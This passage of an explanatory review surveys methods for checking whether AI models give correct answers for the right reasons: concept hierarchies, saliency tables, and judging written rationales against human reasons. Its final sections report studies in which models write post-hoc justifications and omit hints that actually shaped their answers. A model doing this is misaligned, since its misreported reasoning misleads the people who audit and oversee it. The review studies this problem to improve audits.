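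The hierarchy is more clearly useful for describing what the model has learned. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the model's uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people", so most of it was about which kind of person the picture showed. One of the two vehicle groups resolved little uncertainty, possibly because the dataset requires exactly five classes in every group and so splits vehicles arbitrarily in two.

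The method also works on language models. An existing test checks whether a model rates one specific answer, such as "Alberta", as more probable than one general answer, such as "Canada". Boggust and colleagues used WordNet, a large dictionary of word relationships, to compare all the more specific answers with all the more general ones. On questions about occupations, the larger version of BERT, a 2018 language model, ranked the specific answer higher 72% of the time in the old test and 82% in the new one. When they compared all the correct answers at any level with the incorrect occupations, it ranked a correct one higher only 1.2% of the time. That figure is less bad than it looks, because the comparison uses only the most probable answer on each side and the incorrect side has far more candidates.

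A third audit examined labels instead of a model. Four medical coding experts compared the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, with the official hierarchy of 21,116 codes. They found many "unspecified" codes where good practice calls for a precise one. A model trained on these records could learn to assign unspecified codes too, and an audit that treated the labels as correct would not detect the problem. As with Shared Interest, the case studies had few participants (seven experts across two of them) and no comparison with another method.

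Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that Abstraction Alignment reveals little when a model is confident and correct. If a classifier answers "horse" with 99% confidence because of a source tag, there is almost no uncertainty to analyse. The method therefore can't detect that the answer is right for the wrong reason, though SemanticLens or a table of named parts might.

### What each approach can find

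All of these methods reduce the work of marking, but each leaves people with a different job and has different blind spots.

| Approach | What people have to do | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made marks | Name the relevant object and check a sample of marks | Evidence outside the expected region, decision by decision | Shortcuts inside the region, and shortcuts that the marking model shares |
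| Spectral Relevance Analysis | Inspect each group of heatmaps and work out what it has in common | Unsuspected cues that keep the same position | Cues that move, rare cues, and differences in colour or texture |
| Global Saliency | Choose one artefact and supply a model that can find it | Reliance on that artefact, wherever it appears | Every other shortcut |
| Segment Attribution Tables | Choose the names of the parts and check that the segmentation model finds them | Named cues that move or affect few answers | Cues that nobody named, and how much harm a cue does |
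| Counterfactual frequency tables | Choose a segmentation model that names parts, and a realistic way to edit them | Parts whose alteration changes the answer | Images where no single edit changes the answer |
| TCAV | Collect example images of each concept | Reliance on a chosen concept, including a colour or texture | Concepts that nobody tests |
| SemanticLens | List valid and spurious concepts, and inspect neurons that match neither | Unsuspected concepts inside the model, with the images they came from | Concepts spread over many neurons, and how much harm a concept does unless someone tests it |
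| Abstraction Alignment | Supply a hierarchy of concepts and judge whether it suits the task | Confusion between things that people consider unrelated, and problems with the labels | Confident answers that rest on the wrong evidence |

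## Does the scoring carry over to models that write out their reasons?

Large language models can explain their answers in writing, so an auditor can check that text instead of needing a saliency method. The auditor compares the statements in the explanation, or the steps of its argument, with a reference. The reference could be the picture or document that the text describes, a list of facts that a good explanation should mention, or the reasons people gave for the same answer.

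The overlap measures carry over, at least in principle. Suppose a dermatologist calls a lesion a melanoma because of its irregular border, mixed colours and recent growth. A model also answers "melanoma" and gives four reasons: the edge is uneven, there are brown and black areas, the patient has fair skin, and the lesion is on the back. Two of the model's four reasons match the dermatologist's, so the equivalent of saliency coverage (SC) is 0.50. They cover two of the dermatologist's three reasons, so the equivalent of ground truth coverage (GTC) is 0.67.

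But a program can't count matching statements the way it counts pixels. A stricter judge might decide that brown and black areas don't count as mixed colours, and the scores would fall to 0.25 and 0.33. If the model had described the uneven edge in two separate statements, SC would rise from 2/4 to 3/5 without any new evidence. Fair skin may also be a good reason that the dermatologist left out. Every score therefore depends on a judgement about each match, which in large audits usually comes from another language model.

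### Reasons for calling a picture persuasive

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four small open vision-language models on a task with no single right explanation. Each model is given an AI-generated picture and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and must judge whether the picture conveys the message persuasively. Four people had rated each picture from 0 to 10. The researchers turned each rating into a vote by comparing it with that person's usual scores, ignored middling ratings, and kept the pictures on which at least 75% of the votes agreed.

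Two people can call a picture persuasive for different and equally good reasons, so there is no reference text to compare with. Lee and colleagues instead apply three pass-or-fail tests to each rationale:

- **Groundedness:** the picture supports the main claims in the rationale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judges this.
- **Consistency:** the model's answer follows from the rationale. GPT-5 judges this from the text alone.
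- **Sensitivity:** the model becomes less confident in its answer when an image editor weakens the evidence that the rationale cites.

An auditor could count the reasons as right if they pass the first two tests, which gives the same four-cell table as before. The bottom right example is invented, and the others come from the study:

| | Reasons pass both tests | Reasons fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
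| Answer right | The model sees a first aid kit, argues that it doesn't fully represent readiness for a national emergency, and answers "unpersuasive" | The model mistakes the kit for a gift box and answers "unpersuasive" |
| Answer wrong | The model sees a coffee machine in a kitchen and answers "persuasive", though people weren't persuaded | The model describes a coffee machine that isn't there and answers "persuasive" |

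The real coffee machine shows a gap in the tests. The claim is true and supports the answer, so the rationale should pass the first two. Removing the machine would probably also lower the model's confidence, so the rationale should pass the third. But this is the shortcut that worried the researchers, in which a model treats the presence of something related to the message as proof that the picture persuades. The tests check whether the evidence exists and bears on the answer, but not whether it is good enough. Lee and colleagues had to measure this shortcut separately.

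They compared three versions of the models. The first had no extra training, only an instruction to reason before answering. The second was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers regardless of what the written reasoning said. The third was trained on rationales written by larger models. The table shows averages over the four models.

| | No extra training | Rewards for right answers | Training on written rationales |
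|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 56.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Grounded | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Consistent | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Sensitive | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

Training on rationales improved the first three rows but lowered sensitivity. So the models whose texts looked best were less likely to depend on the evidence they cited than models without that training. As with explanation alignment, the separate averages don't show how often a right answer came with a grounded rationale, a share that could be anywhere from 54% to 74.5% here.

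Models sometimes gave correct answers with rationales that were ungrounded or argued for the opposite answer. In one set of results from the models rewarded for right answers, the judge found 31 ungrounded rationales, and 27 of them (87%) came with a correct answer. This training method averaged at most 71.5% accuracy on any of the four models, so an ungrounded rationale did not signal a wrong answer in that set. In another 21 cases the text argued for the opposite of the answer, and 17 of those answers were correct. The numbers are small, but a rationale that argues for the opposite answer can hardly be the reason for the answer given. For example, one model argued that a picture warned persuasively against keeping flammable items near a gas stove, then gave the correct answer, "unpersuasive".

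Asking a model for reasons can also change its answers. Lee and colleagues trained another version of each model on the labels alone, then asked it to give its reasons before answering. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 percentage points, and one model skipped the explanation in 86.4% of cases. If a developer normally uses a model without explanations, an audit that asks for them may examine different decisions from the ones users get.

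### The same verdict on different moral grounds

People's reasons are easier to compare with a model's when people choose them from a fixed list. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short moral questions, 100 from each of five areas. Three people and seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, judged each question. In three of the areas, the people and models also chose their reasons from the same categories, such as harm, truthfulness or promise-keeping.

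The three models named above matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions, about as often as the people agreed with one another (88%). Agreement on reasons was lower. The first two rows below give the Jaccard index (the same calculation as IoU) for the sets of principles that two judges selected. The other two rows give the share of cases in which both judges chose the same category.

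| | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is right or wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason for a verdict about justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A model's overlap with a person (middle column) was low, but only slightly lower than the overlap between people (first column), who often chose different principles. The models agreed with each other much more than people did, at least on the first two rows. An auditor who compared a model with only one person might mistake ordinary human disagreement for a fault in the model.

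There is better evidence that the models really did prefer different reasons from people. In the questions about duties, someone gives an excuse for not doing something, and the judge decides whether it is reasonable and what its status is. People most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the leading models (57.0%) and the open models (55.8%) most often called it morally wrong.

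In one example, a driver is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant, because stealing a car has no bearing on whether one owes the toll, but every model marked it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models judged the theft instead of the link between the excuse and the duty to pay.

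That reading is plausible, but the form allowed only one status, and this excuse is both irrelevant and an admission of wrongdoing. A model could detect both problems and choose the more serious one. Changing the reply to "No because I borrowed this car" could test this, because the new excuse is just as irrelevant but contains nothing immoral. A model that had rejected the first excuse only because of the theft might accept the new one, while a model that had detected the irrelevance would reject both. The study includes a similar case, in which someone won't walk the dog today because they walked it yesterday. Several models rejected that excuse as morally wrong too, although nothing in it is shocking, so the theft can't be the whole explanation.

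Other differences were milder. For everyday wrongs, both people and models chose harm most often, but the leading models chose disrespect in 25.7% of their selections, compared with 18.4% for people. For duties, people chose keeping promises most often (26.9%), while the models chose it much less. This could matter in a new case where breaking a promise hurts nobody, though the study doesn't test whether the models then give different verdicts.

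Machidon and colleagues also compare the overall share of each reason, which can hide disagreement. If a person cites harm in one case and disrespect in another, and a model does the reverse, their overall shares are identical even though they disagree both times. The study shows that a model's verdict can match the human one when its reasons don't, but not how often this happens. The human standard is also narrow, since it comes from five people with a broadly Central European background and the researchers had selected the questions for their moral content.

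### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

In an early study, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V picture quizzes from a medical journal and had physicians check its written reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 35.5% of the cases GPT-4V answered correctly, most often because it misdescribed the picture. The model is now several generations old, so the percentage is only of historical interest.

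Mathematics offers a firmer standard than persuasion or ethics, because a proof is valid or it isn't. Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used problems that ask for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions. For example, what is the largest $C$ for which

$$a^2 + b^2 \ge C\,ab$$

holds for all positive $a$ and $b$? Trying $a = b = 1$ gives $2 \ge C$, which suggests the correct answer, 2. But one case can't show that the inequality holds for every other pair. That follows from $(a-b)^2 \ge 0$, which rearranges to $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$.

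A language model checked each final answer, and four more automated judges each checked the steps for one kind of flaw, such as a conclusion drawn from special cases or a gap in the logic. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five checks. Even strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, scored below 10% by this standard. One model scored 65.5 percentage points lower than it did when only final answers were checked.

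The size of that fall depends on the scoring rule. An educated guess may be enough for someone who only needs the constant, but a solution with even one gap can't serve as a proof. Requiring every step to pass also makes long solutions more likely to fail. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless 30-step solution has only a 55% chance of passing. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics, so these scores are weak evidence about them, but anyone auditing their proofs still has to decide how much each flaw should count.

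### Can a language model judge the reasons?

Lee and colleagues estimate that having three people check a rationale for a minute each would cost about $0.60, while GPT-6 Astra can check one in two seconds for about $0.017. At that price, an auditor could check 10,000 rationales for about $170. How useful these checks are depends on how closely the model's judgments match people's, which varied greatly between their tests.

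Consistency was often easy to judge because many of the rationales state outright whether the picture is persuasive. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 99.6% against the majority vote of three people, who almost never disagreed with each other. However, a model could pass this check just by repeating its answer in the rationale.

Groundedness was much harder to judge. GPT-5's agreement with the majority of people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.145, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, it accepted a rationale about "security personnel" when the picture showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. Splitting each rationale into facts and checking each one caught more bad rationales, but also rejected many that people accepted. Accepting a rationale if more than 60% of its facts passed fixed this, but let bad rationales through again. A threshold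 for highlights creates the same trade-off.

The researchers then wrote more detailed instructions, added five worked examples and replaced GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra. Kappa rose to 0.418. They made all three changes together, so the improvement may owe as much to the instructions as to the stronger model. On a further 300 rationales, the new judge and the majority of three people compared as follows:

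| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 238 | 9 |
| Judge rejected | 33 | 20 |

Lee and colleagues point out that people agreed with 96.4% of the judge's acceptances, and suggest using it as a cautious filter. But people accepted 90.3% of all the rationales, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right almost as often. The judge's rejections were less reliable. It missed 9 of the 29 rationales that people rejected, and 33 of the 53 it did reject (62%) were ones that people accepted.

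The formula for false flags from the section on whole-model scores can also be used with these error rates to correct the totals. The judge rejected 38.5% of the untrained models' rationales and 20.7% of those from models trained on rationales. If its error rates were the same as on the 300 examples, the shares that should have been rejected would be about 46% and 15%. The judge would then have understated the benefit of training, because wrongly accepting some rationales and wrongly rejecting others narrows the gap between the two totals. The corrected figures are rough because the estimate uses only 29 rejected examples, but they show why a judge's error rates should be reported with its verdicts.

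### Models that check their own explanations

Developers often let a model review its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models would notice a wrong explanation attached to a right answer. Each model first had to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation, without admitting that the explanation was false. The sample response to "What is 2 + 2?" was 4, with a muddled explanation about carrying that leads to five. The same model then received the question and the response, and had to say whether the answer was correct but the reasoning wrong or misleading.

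The models agreed that this was so in 79% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 100% for GPT-4o, 67% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 47% for GPT-5. Mancoridis and Hitzig also tried other combinations:

| What the model had to write | Share of cases in which it later agreed that it had |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right explanation | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | 90% |
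| Right answer, incomplete explanation | 46% |

The test can't show that GPT-5 overlooks half of all bad explanations, because no person judged the explanations in this comparison. If GPT-5 tried to write a false explanation but produced a sound one, then correctly called it sound, the test would count this as a failure. The right response is also always "yes", so a model that said "yes" to everything would score 100%. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree. A test of judges would need a mix of sound and unsound explanations that people had already checked.

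The result for incomplete explanations has a further problem, because the example of one in the models' instructions is actually complete. The example task is to pick the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. According to the paper, one would also need to check 5. But if 11 had any factors besides 1 and itself, one of them would be no larger than $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$, so checking 2 and 3 is enough. A model that followed this example might well write a complete explanation and then correctly not label it incomplete. The 46% is therefore weak evidence that models overlook missing steps.

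Even a model that always agrees with itself may be a poor judge. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's overall score on their consistency tests with how often it repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. A typical mistake in triage was to give broadly sensible advice but leave out when the patient should seek urgent help. A model that treats such advice as complete when writing it will probably also rate it as complete when checking it.

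The relationship held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic. With only about ten models to compare, some other difference between them could explain the pattern. The pattern is still a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own reasoning as an independent check.

### Why a correct reason may not be the real one

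A model may not have reached its answer by the reasoning in its written explanation, even if people have checked the explanation and found every statement true and every step valid. For example, it could have recognised a familiar exam question, remembered the answer, and then written a textbook argument for it.

Training can encourage models to justify their answers after the fact. Lee and colleagues gave larger models the correct label, asked them to justify it, and trained smaller models on the resulting rationales. The smaller models resemble the justification-writing component that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, except that they write their reasons before they answer, so the text can influence the answer. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out justification after the fact. Having GPT-5 correct faulty rationales in the training data didn't reliably improve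 accuracy, which rose slightly in two of the models and fell slightly in the other two.

Their sensitivity test partly checks whether a model's answer depends on the evidence its rationale cites. For the message "Use an exercise ball to balance your body", if a rationale cites the contrast between a figure on a chair and one on a ball, the editor weakens that contrast and the model answers again. Edits aimed at the cited evidence lowered the model's confidence in 66.7% of cases on average. Random edits lowered it in 46.1% of cases, and visible edits meant to leave the persuasiveness unchanged lowered it in 49.1%. The cited evidence therefore mattered more than an arbitrary detail would, but the models rewarded for right answers scored 59.2%, which is not far above the rates for the other two kinds of edit. Some failures also come from the editing, since only 74.9% of the edits had shifted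 the persuasiveness in the intended direction when people compared the original and edited pictures.

The test changes the picture rather than the written reasoning, so passing it doesn't show that the reasoning affected the answer. A model could decide directly from the contrast and also write about it. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a serious error into its reasoning, it probably didn't need those steps.

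Neither test reveals evidence that the text leaves out. To look for such evidence, a researcher can add a cue and check whether the model mentions using it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint had influenced it, they checked whether its written reasons mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

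An audit that compared those texts with an expert's reasons could have given them high marks. If the hinted answer was correct, the argument for it might also be correct, and every statement could match the expert's list. Only asking the question without the hint would show that the model had needed it. But the researchers knew which cue to look for because they had put it there, as with planted artefacts in images.
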